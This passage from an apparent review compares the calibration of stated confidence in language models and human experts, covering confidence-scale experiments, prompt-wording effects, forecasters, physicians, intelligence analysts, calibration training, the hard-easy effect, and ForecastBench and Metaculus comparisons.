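Dai and Wang also tested scales ranging from 0–5 to 0–100, and conclude that 0–20 works best. This is surprising because the models already used multiples of five for 89 to 97% of their reports on the 0–100 scale, and those multiples match the 21 levels of the 0–20 scale. Simply converting the numbers would hardly change how varied the reports were. But on MMLU, GPT-5.2's reports on the 0–20 scale were as varied as if it had used about seven values equally often, up from about three on the 0–100 scale.

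The case for 0–20 rests mostly on meta-d′ ("meta-d-prime"), which Maniscalco and Lau introduced in 2012. It builds on d′, a standard measure of how well someone tells two kinds of case apart. Suppose a radiologist calls 84% of scans with a tumour positive, and 16% of scans without one. Then

d′ = z(0.84) − z(0.16) ≈ 1 − (−1) = 2

where z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Now imagine an ideal observer who uses all the evidence behind each answer to set their confidence as well. Meta-d′ is the d′ that this observer would need in order to show the radiologist's actual pattern of confidence in right and wrong answers. The ratio meta-d′/d′ is called metacognitive efficiency. A ratio of 1 means that the radiologist's confidence makes full use of the evidence behind the answers, and a lower ratio means that some of it is lost.

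In this standard method, d′ comes from the answers and meta-d′ from the confidence. Dai and Wang's printed formulas take both from the confidence:

d′ = z(H₁) − z(F₁)

meta-d′ = z(H₂) − z(F₂)

H₁ and H₂ are both the share of right answers with confidence above some cutoff, and F₁ and F₂ are the same share for wrong answers, so d′ and meta-d′ can differ only if their cutoffs do. If the cutoffs are the same, the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 1 for every model, however poor its confidence reports. The cutoffs for meta-d′ are 90% and 95% of the scale. The cutoff for d′ is described as the model's "own Type-1 decision criterion", but a multiple-choice question or a mathematics problem has no obvious criterion of that kind.

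The second formula is not the standard meta-d′ either. For example, an ideal observer with a d′ of 2 who reports high confidence when the evidence is at least one standard deviation from the point of indifference will do so for 59% of right answers and 14% of wrong ones. This observer's meta-d′ is 2 by definition, but the printed formula gives about 1.3, which would make the observer look inefficient.

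Dai and Wang's results suggest that this is more than a mistake in the write-up. Dividing each model's meta-d′ by its ratio recovers the d′ they used, which is between 1.92 and 2.01 for all six models on the standard scale. Yet the models' accuracy ranges from 68% to 81%, which would correspond to a d′ of about 0.9 to 1.8 on a balanced two-way task. These tasks are not two-way, so the exact values would differ, but a measure of skill should still differ between the models. The ratio is therefore roughly meta-d′ divided by two, and it doesn't correct for skill at the task.

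So the claim that a 0–20 scale improves metacognitive efficiency is unsupported. The printed meta-d′ values do support a weaker claim, that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better on the 0–20 scale than on the 0–100 scale when measured at a single cut. Average meta-d′ over the six models and a smaller Llama model rose from 1.51 on the 0–100 scale to 1.59 on the 0–20 scale, and it rose for every model. An AUROC for each scale would be a better test, because a single cut falls in different places on different scales. "Above 90%" means 19 or 20 on the 0–20 scale, but only the top value on the 0–10 and 0–5 scales.

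The improvement in calibration also depends on how it is measured. On MMLU, GPT-5.2's ECE fell from 0.082 to 0.054 when Dai and Wang grouped its reports into bins of equal width, but only from 0.051 to 0.048 when each bin held the same number of answers. Llama 4 Maverick showed the same pattern, so most of the apparent gain came from the choice of bins. A 0–20 scale seems harmless and may help a little, but this evidence is too weak to justify making it a standard.

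### Scales with unusual ends

Raising the lower bound of the confidence scale from 0 to 20 made no significant difference. But a scale from 60 to 100 lowered the printed meta-d′ for every model, from 1.84 to 1.38 for GPT-5.2 and from 1.22 to 0.85 for Qwen3-30B. The models did not spread their reports over the new range. The middle 90% of Qwen3-30B's reports covered only 3.1% of it, little more than one point.

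Dai and Wang read this as a failure to adapt, which is partly fair. But their prompt gave the numbers a new meaning. If 60 means no confidence, then 95 is 87.5% of the way up the scale. A model that still used 95 as an ordinary percentage would seem less sure after the conversion and would fall below the 90% cutoff, which is 96 on the new scale. The half-range format for people avoids this conflict because 50% on a two-choice question keeps its usual meaning.

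Scales with irregular ranges give clearer evidence that models choose numbers out of habit. On scales such as 0–73 and 14–86, 69 to 83% of the models' reports were still multiples of five, although only about one in five of the available numbers is. On a scale from 3 to 38, between 9 and 21% of reports fell clearly outside the range.

### Rewording the confidence question

*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) notes that studies which change the prompt usually change the answer too, so a shift in confidence may be a reasonable response to a different answer. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* by keeping the answers fixed. DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 each answered 99 trivia questions and then, in a second query, gave the probability that each answer was true. The researchers then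 asked about the same answers in two other ways, once with a paraphrase and once by asking for the probability that the answer was wrong, which they subtracted from 100%.

The new wordings changed confidence by 4 to 8 points on average, and between 4 and 9 of the 99 answers crossed a threshold of 80%. A system that showed users every answer above 80% and sent the rest to a human checker would handle those answers differently depending on the wording. Some of the change may be ordinary variation between runs, especially for Claude, whose randomness the researchers could not control. Neither new wording was consistently better. The paraphrase raised DeepSeek's AUROC from 0.920 to 0.944 and lowered Claude's from 0.959 to 0.927, but with only eight or nine wrong answers per model, differences this small could be due to chance.

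Timing had a larger effect on DeepSeek. Its ECE was 0.029 when it gave its confidence together with the answer, but 0.133 when the same question came in a second query. In the second query, its average confidence was 78%, although 91% of its answers were right. Claude's ECE rose much less, from 0.048 to 0.075.

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, measured how much the confidence of 11 models varied when the instruction to answer was reworded but the question stayed the same. They compared only replies with the same meaning. The standard deviation of stated confidence across wordings averaged only about 1 point on science questions and 2 points on trivia about less-known subjects.

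Small variation is not always a good sign, because a model that writes 95 after every answer shows no variation. Xia and colleagues therefore also checked whether confidence changes when a model gives an answer with a different meaning. A score of 0 means that confidence differs no more between conflicting answers than between equivalent ones. Averaged over the models, stated confidence scored 0.03 on the science questions and 0.07 on the trivia. The default values in Dai and Wang's data would produce this same pattern, in which confidence varies little and hardly depends on the answer.

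Changing the scale can also leave a large error in place. Karmakar and Chatterjee asked five small models to state their confidence as a decimal between 0 and 1, and then as a percentage, on a hard set of ten-option questions. With decimals, the models' average confidence was 60 to 78 points higher than their accuracy. All five remained overconfident with percentages, and four shifted by less than 10 points. The wording of the task sometimes affected whether a model gave a readable confidence at all. With one wording, Mistral-7B did so in fewer than 5% of its replies on three of the five question sets.

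Larger changes of format can make the confidence reports nearly unrelated. Ghosh and colleagues compared their small models' confidence numbers from 0 to 100 with the same models' verbal labels and their choices to answer or pass. The numbers correlated at 0.13 with the labels and −0.07 with the choices, while the labels and choices correlated at 0.25. The first two correlations somewhat exaggerate the disagreement, because 87% of the numbers were 90 or higher and had little room to vary.

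### Similar effects with different causes

Both people and models are less confident in some claims when the claims come from someone else. The students in the experiment by Hansson and colleagues gave other people's intervals a lower probability than the people who produced them had. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models rated the same multiple-choice answer in two settings, presented either as their own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. They were more confident when it was presented as their own. The causes probably differ. According to naïve sampling, the students gave lower probabilities because they recalled different examples than the people who produced the intervals. For the models, the question and answer stayed the same and only the supposed source changed.

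People and models may also differ in how fine a scale they can use. Dai and Wang cite research that found five to seven categories work best for people, while they recommend 21 for models. The figure of 21 is doubtful for the reasons above. They attribute models' tendency to report round numbers to how often such numbers occur in training text. Their evidence is that Llama 4 Maverick puts 92% of its leading token probability on multiples of five on the 0–100 scale and 67% on the 0–20 scale. But a model's reports come directly from these probabilities, so a match between the two cannot show what causes the tendency.

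People are more overconfident when they produce an interval than when they judge a statement, and this is the largest effect of question format in people. The model studies described here measured confidence in single answers, so they cannot show whether models have the same weakness. A study that compared experts' 90% intervals with a model's ratings of its own answers could find the experts 40 points more overconfident, even if they would have matched the model on two-choice questions.

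## How well does experts' stated confidence match how often they are right?

Any comparison between models and "human experts" also depends on which experts take part. Ordinary people answering general-knowledge questions provide a rough baseline. *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) summarises typical results, in which people are right about 60% of the time when they state 70% confidence and about 75% of the time when they state 90%. In one set of studies, people were wrong about 20% of the time when they said they were certain, yet they trusted those answers enough to bet money on them. Some professions do much better than this baseline, and physicians have sometimes done much worse.

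### From rain to pneumonia

Weather forecasters are the usual example of good calibration. The US National Weather Service has given the public a probability of rain since 1965, so its forecasters have had plenty of practice. *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) concluded from several American programmes that forecasters could give reliable probabilities for rain and temperature. According to a guide to calibration by the Behavioural Insights Team (2025), a consultancy, when forecasters predicted an 80% chance of rain, it rained about 80% of the time.

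The guide contrasts them with nine physicians who judged whether patients had pneumonia in more than 1,500 cases. When these physicians were 80% sure, they were right only about 20% of the time. The figures come from a study at an outpatient clinic, first published in 1981 and reprinted as Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead (2009), *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting*. The study also found that the physicians took sensible account of how well particular symptoms predicted pneumonia. Their estimates were far too high, but still helped show which patients were more likely to be ill.

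Newer evidence points the same way. AuntMinnie's *Health practitioners overestimate likelihood of disease, study says*, a report on a radiology news site, describes a survey in which practitioners estimated the chance of disease in written scenarios. Senior physicians put the chance of pneumonia at 95% after a positive X-ray and 50% after a negative one, while the scientific literature supports 46–65% and 10–19%. The physicians' odds of pneumonia were 19 times higher after a positive X-ray than after a negative one (19 to 1 versus 1 to 1), while the published ranges allow a factor of 17 at most. So they seem to overrate the X-ray somewhat, but the larger problem is that they overestimate the chance of pneumonia whatever the result. The patients were hypothetical, so the survey doesn't measure how often the physicians' own diagnoses are right.

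Intelligence analysts can be underconfident rather than overconfident. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts by 15 Canadian government analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa. Internal versions of the reports gave each forecast a numerical probability, from 0 to 10 chances in 10, and outside experts later established what had happened. The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their AUROC, which measures how well the forecasts separated events that happened from events that did not, was also 0.94. But the analysts were underconfident by about 8 percentage points. The correction that best fitted the data changed their 75% forecasts to 90% and their 25% forecasts to 10%.

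Managers and colleagues reviewed the forecasts before they went out, so these numbers partly reflect the organisation's work. Mandel and Barnes had to leave out forecasts with vague wording, such as "could", and forecasts whose outcome was unclear. When they added the vague forecasts back as 50% forecasts, the Brier score worsened from 0.074 to 0.097, which is still good. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, translated 2,013 verbal forecasts into numbers and again found good calibration with some underconfidence.

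The largest data set comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 volunteers made on 344 questions over three years. The volunteers were well educated and followed the news, but the project did not select them for expertise in the topics. On average they were 65.4% sure of the outcome they thought most likely, and they were right 63.3% of the time. They were more overconfident at the top of the scale, where forecasts made with 95% confidence came true 90% of the time and "certain" ones only 84%.

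Moore and colleagues compare their forecasters to meteorologists, partly because the two groups had similar Brier scores (0.14 for the forecasters in the last week of each question, and 0.13 for meteorologists predicting next-day rain). Similar Brier scores are weak evidence of similar calibration, because the score also depends on how predictable the events are. The forecasters' calibration curve is better evidence, and it stays close to the ideal line except near 100%.

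It is hard to be well calibrated about geopolitics. Moore and colleagues report that the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who followed political experts for many years, found they were overconfident by 12 points on average. Their overconfidence exceeded 20 points for long-term forecasts in their own fields and was about 3 points for short-term forecasts outside them. Someone who wanted to show that a model was better or worse calibrated than "experts" in world politics could therefore choose a human benchmark anywhere from 8 points underconfident to 20 points overconfident.

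### Feedback, scores and accountability

The Behavioural Insights Team attributes the contrast between forecasters and physicians to differences in feedback. A weather forecaster makes thousands of similar predictions and often learns the outcome within hours, while a physician may wait much longer to find out whether a diagnosis was correct.

There is also a theoretical reason why feedback should help. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, show that people whose probabilities are coherent should always expect to be calibrated if they learn each outcome before making the next judgment. Without feedback, they should expect this for a set of similar events only if they regard the events as independent. Suppose an analyst makes ten forecasts at 70% that all depend on whether one ceasefire holds. Either all ten come true or none do, so the analyst will be right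 100% or 0% of the time, even if 70% was reasonable for each forecast. An analyst who learned the first outcome would change the other nine forecasts. Such shared causes make a record erratic but don't push it in one direction, so they can't explain why so many groups are overconfident. Kadane and Lichtenstein thought the earlier findings of overconfidence were probably sound.

Tetlock's experts had neither prompt feedback nor rewards for accuracy. The tournament forecasters had regular Brier scores and a public leaderboard, and they had to give a probability for every outcome. It is hard to say which of these differences mattered. If feedback was the main cause, the forecasters should have improved as they received more of it. But they were well calibrated from the start, and those with three years of experience were no better than those with one. The Canadian analysts also did well without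 systematic feedback on their accuracy.

Mandel and Barnes suggest that accountability explains the analysts' caution. Analysts have to defend their forecasts to sceptical managers and officials, and a confident mistake on an important issue can have serious consequences. Median underconfidence was 7 points for forecasts of greater importance to policy and 4 points for the rest, which is consistent with this explanation. The explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because the study did not vary accountability experimentally.

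### What training changes

The causal evidence on training is better because Moore and colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to it. Before making their first forecast, people took a one-hour course that taught them to consider how often similar events had happened, average several opinions, use statistical models where they could, and watch for overconfidence and excessive caution. The researchers also randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams of about 15.

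| | Average confidence | Right | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| Team, training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

Training roughly halved overconfidence among people working alone, mostly by lowering their confidence. The benefit lasted through the forecasting year, perhaps because everyone kept receiving scores. The benefit was small in absolute terms, since even the untrained forecasters were only about 4 points overconfident.

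Gains from calibration training are less reliable when the task changes. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people 11 sessions of 200 judgments each, with calibration feedback after each session. Nearly all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. It carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. Stone and Opel (2000) trained people over six two-hour sessions. According to Moore and colleagues, the benefits of both programmes faded over time and were limited outside the training context.

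Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, give a likely reason. They tested 70 Canadian analysts before and after a commercial calibration course of three to four hours. The analysts answered true/false questions about which of two cities was larger, and gave 90% intervals for city populations. Before the course they were overconfident on the intervals, as people usually are, but underconfident on the true/false questions. Afterwards they were less confident on both, which improved their intervals but made them more underconfident on the true/false questions.

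Averaged over the two tasks, overconfidence fell from 21 points to 1, but the average size of the gap between confidence and accuracy, ignoring its direction, fell only from 33 points to 19. Analysts who improved more on one task did not tend to improve more on the other. The study had no untrained control group, and the course dwelt much more on overconfidence than on underconfidence, so a more balanced course might do better. Still, the result fits a suspicion that Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein (1983) raised in *Categorical Confidence* that successful training may teach people which way to move their numbers without giving them a better sense of what they know. Such an adjustment is useful only while the next task has the same bias as the last one.

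### The hard-easy effect

The bias in people's confidence depends partly on how difficult the task is. In 1977, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found that people were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. The switch from overconfidence to underconfidence came where people got about 80% of the questions right.

Three years later, in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) checked whether people who knew about the effect could avoid it. They gave 500 two-choice questions to 12 untrained people, 15 people with earlier calibration training, and eight researchers and assistants (including themselves) who knew the literature on overconfidence. A typical question asked which of two cities had more inhabitants.

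They sorted the questions in advance by the ratio of the two numbers being compared, assuming that two cities of similar size are harder to tell apart. If they had instead called questions "hard" because participants got them wrong, bad luck alone would have made the participants look overconfident on those questions.

| | Untrained | Trained | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | 68% | 75% |
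| Average confidence | 74% | 65% | 68% |
| Overconfidence | 6 points | −3 points | −7 points |
| Sensitivity to difficulty | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Share right at which the group would be neither over- nor underconfident | 78% | 63% | 58% |

Sensitivity here is the rise in confidence from hard to easy questions divided by the rise in the share of right answers:

sensitivity = (confidence_easy − confidence_hard) / (accuracy_easy − accuracy_hard)

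The ideal sensitivity is 1, which means that confidence rises as much as accuracy does. Over all participants, accuracy rose from 58% on the hard questions to 81% on the easy ones. At a sensitivity of 0.37, confidence would rise by only about 9 points over the same range. The researchers' confidence was more sensitive than the other participants', but they were underconfident, apparently because they had tried too hard to avoid overconfidence.

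Erev, Wallsten and Budescu argued in 1994 that random error in people's judgments can produce overconfidence and underconfidence at the same time, even without a psychological bias. Suppose someone gets 90% of 200 easy questions right and 60% of 200 hard ones. They would be perfectly calibrated if they stated 90% for every easy question and 60% for every hard one. But one time in four, at random, they mistake an easy question for a hard one or the reverse, and state the wrong number.

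| | Average confidence | Right | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 82.5% | 90% | −7.5 points |
| Hard questions | 67.5% | 60% | 7.5 points |
| Answers given 90% | 90% | 82.5% | 7.5 points |
| Answers given 60% | 60% | 67.5% | −7.5 points |
| All questions | 75% | 75% | 0 |

This person has no general tendency to be too sure or too cautious, but still shows a clear hard-easy effect. They also look overconfident whenever they state 90%, because some of those answers are to hard questions they mistook for easy ones. Their sensitivity is 0.5, between that of the untrained people and the researchers in the real experiment. Errors of this size could therefore explain much of what Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found, and they noted that the hard-easy effect could be a form of regression to the mean.

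Noise probably doesn't explain all of the mismatch between confidence and accuracy. Klayman and colleagues designed their experiments to separate this statistical effect from real bias, and they still found some overall overconfidence, which varied with the subject of the questions but not with their difficulty. Contrary to the usual pattern, the Canadian analysts were more underconfident on harder forecasts (a median of 11 points) than on easier ones (4 points). Mandel remarked in Policy Options, a Canadian magazine, that it is hard to be overconfident when you are right most of the time. That helps to explain why the analysts were underconfident overall, but not why they were more so on the harder forecasts. Random error doesn't easily explain their underconfidence either, since it tends to make high probabilities look too high, so deliberate caution seems more likely.

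This effect makes it risky to call a person or a profession "overconfident". On the figures above, the untrained group would be overconfident on a test where they got 68% right, well calibrated at 78% and probably underconfident at 90%. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff likewise suggested that their trained group's good calibration may have been luck, because the test happened to be about as hard as the one the group had trained on. Giving two agents the same questions doesn't remove the problem, because questions that are hard for one may be easy for the other. A fair comparison needs results at several levels of difficulty, or at least at similar accuracy.

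### When colleagues say "80%"

Group averages also hide large differences between individuals. The 12 untrained people in the 500-question experiment all answered the same questions in the same format, but their average confidence ranged from 66% to 84%, and their overconfidence from −1 to 17 points. With 500 questions, luck typically changes a person's share of right answers by only about 2 points, so most of that spread must reflect real differences between people. Higher confidence did not simply reflect greater skill, since the researchers were right more often than the untrained people but stated lower confidence.

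Overconfidence also varied widely in the tournament, with a standard deviation of 9.4 points among untrained forecasters who worked alone. Luck explains part of this, since it would produce a spread of about 6 points among people who each forecast 65 questions, the average number. Forecasters also chose which questions to answer, so some may have faced harder ones.

These figures don't show whether the same people stay more confident than others from one year to the next. Klayman and colleagues found stable individual differences in overconfidence across sets of questions. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* found that the forecasting skill of 743 participants in the tournament was consistent over two years, but that result concerns accuracy. It is less clear how far a person's habit of choosing high or low numbers, apart from how much they know, persists over years, though training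 can evidently shift it.

Colleagues also differ in how they act on a probability. Christensen-Szalanski's *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment* found that most physicians seemed to have a cutoff above which they acted as though the patient had pneumonia. The cutoffs varied widely, so the same estimate could lead one physician to treat a patient and another to wait.

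## How do people and models compare on the same questions?

Confidence depends heavily on how hard the questions are, so the best comparisons give people and models the same ones. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) did this in five studies, comparing Americans from an online panel with the free versions of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini (at first called Bard). The last two studies also included Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku.

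### Five tasks

In one task, 502 people predicted the winners of the coming week's American football games, with about 50 people taking part each week for ten weeks. Another 106 people predicted the winners of nine Academy Awards the day before the ceremony. In a drawing game, 164 people guessed what 20 quick sketches showed. In a trivia task, 110 people answered 22 questions, such as whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players had hit exactly one home run in 2024. Another 110 people answered 30 questions about an unnamed university, and nobody could look up the answers.

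People and chatbots rated their confidence in each answer and estimated their total score at the end. In the last three tasks, they also estimated their score beforehand, after a short practice round. The chatbots did the football task once a week and repeated the other four tasks 15, 30, 100 and 100 times, respectively. The table gives average scores and estimates as percentages of the number of questions.

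| Task | Who | Right | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | People | 61% | | 59% |
| | ChatGPT-3.5 | 66% | | 67% |
| | Bard | 57% | | 66% |
| Academy Awards | People | 41% | | 48% |
| | ChatGPT-3.5 | 58% | | 65% |
| | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 68% | | 68% |
| Drawings | People | 62% | 66% | 64% |
| | ChatGPT-4 | 63% | 66% | 80% |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 5% | 50% | 72% |
| Trivia | People | 52% | 51% | 44% |
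| | ChatGPT-4o | 63% | 78% | 78% |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 45% | 67% | 75% |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 73% | 64% | 68% |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 60% | 67% | 62% |
| University | People | 52% | 60% | 56% |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 54% | 76% | 76% |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 56% | 59% | 67% |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 64% | 63% | 68% |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 47% | 60% | 58% |

In the football study, people got 60.6% of games right and estimated 58.7%, so as a group they were slightly underconfident. Individual estimates were much less accurate, with the typical person's estimate 15.7 points away from their own score, compared with 9.4 points for ChatGPT. With about 15 games a week, luck alone would typically put a score about 10 points away from even a perfectly judged estimate, so ChatGPT could hardly have done better. Its estimates were this accurate because they were nearly the same every week, while people's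 estimates varied widely.

Cash and colleagues made 24 comparisons of the typical gap between estimate and score. The gap was smaller for the chatbots in 13, smaller for people in 7, and level in 4. But each comparison was between many different people and repeated runs of one model, whose estimates vary little. The Academy Awards result is also weaker than it looks, because all 15 Gemini runs covered the same nine awards.

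### Before and after the task

People and chatbots differed most clearly when Cash and colleagues asked them to estimate their scores before and after a task. In all three studies, people and Haiku lowered their estimates afterwards, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Sonnet raised theirs, although ChatGPT's barely changed in the last two studies. When asked to identify 20 sketches, Gemini predicted that it would get 10 right. It recognised fewer than one on average, then estimated that it had got 14 right.

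Cash and colleagues conclude that people learn from doing a task and that chatbots mostly don't, perhaps because chatbots have no feeling of struggling with a question. The evidence is fairly strong for chatbots but mixed for people. Lowering their estimates made people more accurate when they had started too high. On the trivia questions, they had started about right, and lowering their estimates left them underconfident. People would show the same pattern if they simply lowered their estimates after a hard test.

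The drawing game is the best evidence that people did more than lower every estimate by the same amount. Their average estimate fell by only 0.23 sketches, but their typical error fell by 0.59, which is more than a uniform reduction of 0.23 could have produced.

On the trivia questions, people's estimates of their total also contradicted their ratings of single answers. The rating scale started at 50%, the chance of guessing right, so their ratings implied at least 11 right answers out of 22, but afterwards they estimated 9.7 on average. These calibration results are based on the totals, so they don't show whether answers that people rate at 90% are right as often as answers that chatbots rate at 90%.

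Ratings of single answers show how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In the drawing game, the AUROC was between 0.74 and 0.79 for people and both chatbots. In the other four studies, people's ratings were close to chance, at 0.50 to 0.58, and the chatbots' ranged from 0.48 to 0.75. These figures pool everyone's answers, which puts people at a disadvantage if one person's 70% means the same as another's 90%. When Cash and colleagues averaged a separate AUROC for each participant in the university study, people did better than Sonnet and Haiku, though discrimination was still poor for all of them.

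Whether the same questions were hard for people and chatbots depended on the task. In the drawing game, mostly the same words were hard for people and ChatGPT, with a correlation of 0.87 between their accuracies. On the trivia questions, the correlation between people's accuracy and each chatbot's was at most 0.21, so largely different questions were hard for people and chatbots.

All these chatbots date from late 2023 to March 2025. Cash and colleagues suggest that newer versions were no better at judging themselves, but the tasks changed along with the versions, so their data cannot separate the effect of the version from that of the task. Newer models may err in the other direction, as DeepSeek Flash did when Meyer and colleagues asked it to rate its earlier trivia answers.

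### Confidence as a decision to answer

The timing of a quiz buzz measures confidence without requiring players to state a number. *GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) used 243 quiz questions, each a series of clues that gradually become easier. Seventeen teams of experienced trivia players competed against each other and against GPT-4o, GPT-4 and the small model Mistral-7B. Whoever buzzed first could answer, and an early wrong answer lost points, so a good player had to know how much to trust a guess.

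GPT-4 and GPT-4o buzzed with wrong answers much more often than the human teams did. To separate confidence from knowledge, Sung and colleagues also had 15 players write down a guess after every clue and say whether they would buzz. For most of each question, players with the right answer said they would buzz more than half the time, while models with the right answer buzzed less than 45% of the time. Even the stronger models buzzed less often than people when they were right and usually more often when they were wrong.

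However, the question writers could see GPT-3.5's guess and confidence as they wrote, and their instructions encouraged clues that produced confident wrong guesses. Such questions will make similar models look overconfident. The models also buzzed when their token confidence reached a threshold, which Sung and colleagues had set using older, easier questions and which may have been too low for these. The contest therefore shows that people can avoid being misled by clues that mislead models, but it provides little evidence about how the two compare on ordinary questions, or about stated confidence.

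Sung and colleagues also propose a score for models, CalScore, which takes account of when people know the answer. For one question it is

CalScore = 1 − r(average over clues of (1 − h) × g × c)

Here c is the model's confidence, g is 1 for a right guess and −1 for a wrong one, h is the share of human teams that have already answered correctly, and r rescales the result to between 0 and 1. Lower scores are better. A wrong guess at 90% confidence counts −0.9 if no team has answered correctly yet and −0.18 if 80% of them have. The weighting makes sense because users are least able to catch a model's mistake when they don't know the answer.

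But CalScore does not reward a model for stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is p, the expected value of g × c is (2p − 1)c. At p = 0.6, this is 0.12 for a stated confidence of 60% and 0.20 for 100%, so the model scores better by exaggerating. CalScore partly measures accuracy and how high the stated confidence is, and it can disagree with ordinary calibration measures. GPT-4o's stated confidence had a better ECE than GPT-4's (0.224 against 0.259) but a slightly worse CalScore (0.604 against 0.588).

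### Does confidence fall when questions get harder?

People's confidence changes too little with difficulty, so they tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. This is called the hard-easy effect. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025), Xu, Wen and colleagues found that models' confidence often changes even less. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B on science questions at high-school, college and expert level. The comparison is indirect because the human results come from earlier work by Moore and Healy, whose questions Xu and colleagues could not obtain.

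On two sets of 100 open-ended questions, GPT-4o's stated confidence was higher on the harder set, even though its accuracy was lower. On the easier set, the model was right 74% of the time and stated 77% confidence on average. On the harder set, it was right 31% of the time and stated 87% confidence on average.

Xu and colleagues then used separate prompts to measure confidence and collect answers. The confidence prompt gave the model ten questions and asked only how many it could answer correctly. GPT-4o's estimate now fell from 75% on the easier set to 25% on the harder set, a somewhat larger drop than in its actual accuracy, which fell from 74% to 36%.

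On the science questions, Xu and colleagues report that the new method cut GPT-4o's average ECE by 58% compared with asking for an answer and its confidence together. But their results seem to swap the averages for GPT-4o and Claude. GPT-4o's nine separate figures average 23.2 points when the answer and confidence are requested together and 13.2 with the new method, which is a smaller but still large reduction of 43%.

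This may be related to the drawing game result, where ChatGPT and Gemini also gave higher estimates after answering than before. One possible explanation is that a model treats the answers it has already written as evidence of its knowledge of the subject. People's estimates fell in the same game, so a researcher who asks for estimates only afterwards will find a larger difference between people and these models than one who asks only beforehand.

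The models also predicted higher scores when Xu and colleagues told them to answer as an expert than as a layperson, although their accuracy hardly changed. A real expert who was more confident than a layperson would usually also get more answers right.

### Forecasting against the best people

Forecasting allows a closer comparison, because people and models both give probabilities that are later scored against the outcomes. The usual human standard is superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters on two kinds of question. Dataset questions come from regularly updated records, such as share prices, and market questions come from prediction platforms.

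In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* put the best model's Brier score at 0.101 and the superforecasters' at 0.081, where lower is better. Early in 2026, the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported a gap of 0.017 and projected that it would close in November. By July, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best was from Cassi AI, and others were from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, where superforecasters had still led in April.

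However, these results come from different questions. The superforecasters last made forecasts for ForecastBench in 2024, and the newest models have answered none of the same questions. The institute adjusts the scores for difficulty and acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable with time. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, complained about comparing improving AI systems with a fixed human baseline. The company has a commercial interest in the outcome, but its point is sound. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

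*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) describes another weakness of market questions. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price, and a forecaster who copies it will score well. By 11 August, none of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark, including Cassi's system and the superforecaster median, had clearly beaten the price. A good score on these questions may therefore reflect the market's confidence more than the forecaster's.

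The forecasting platform Metaculus provides better evidence, because its professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same questions over the same period. In spring 2026, Metaculus compared a team of ten professionals with a team of ten leading bots on 99 questions and hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. The bots scored −1.25 relative to the professionals (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), where zero is a tie. A year earlier, the score was −20.03. The professionals won 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

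*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reported an even smaller gap between bots and professionals. The bots scored −0.26, and the difference from zero was far from significant. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. As teams, the best AI systems were therefore roughly level with professional forecasters at the end of 2026, while the best individual people remained slightly ahead.

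Even when people and bots get similar scores, their 70% forecasts may not come true equally often, because scores also depend on how much information the forecasts contain. Most of the leading bots also search for news and combine several forecasts, so their final number can differ considerably from what a single chatbot would state.

### Pushing forecasts away from 50%

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, from the investment firm Bridgewater, which had to correct its models for too much caution. Several AI agents research a question separately, then a supervising agent looks for disagreements, searches for more evidence and produces a joint forecast. On two rounds of ForecastBench questions, the system had a Brier score of 0.108, compared with 0.111 for superforecasters, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. The questions had already resolved,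 so later news could have leaked into the searches, but the measured leakage affected only 1.65% of search results.

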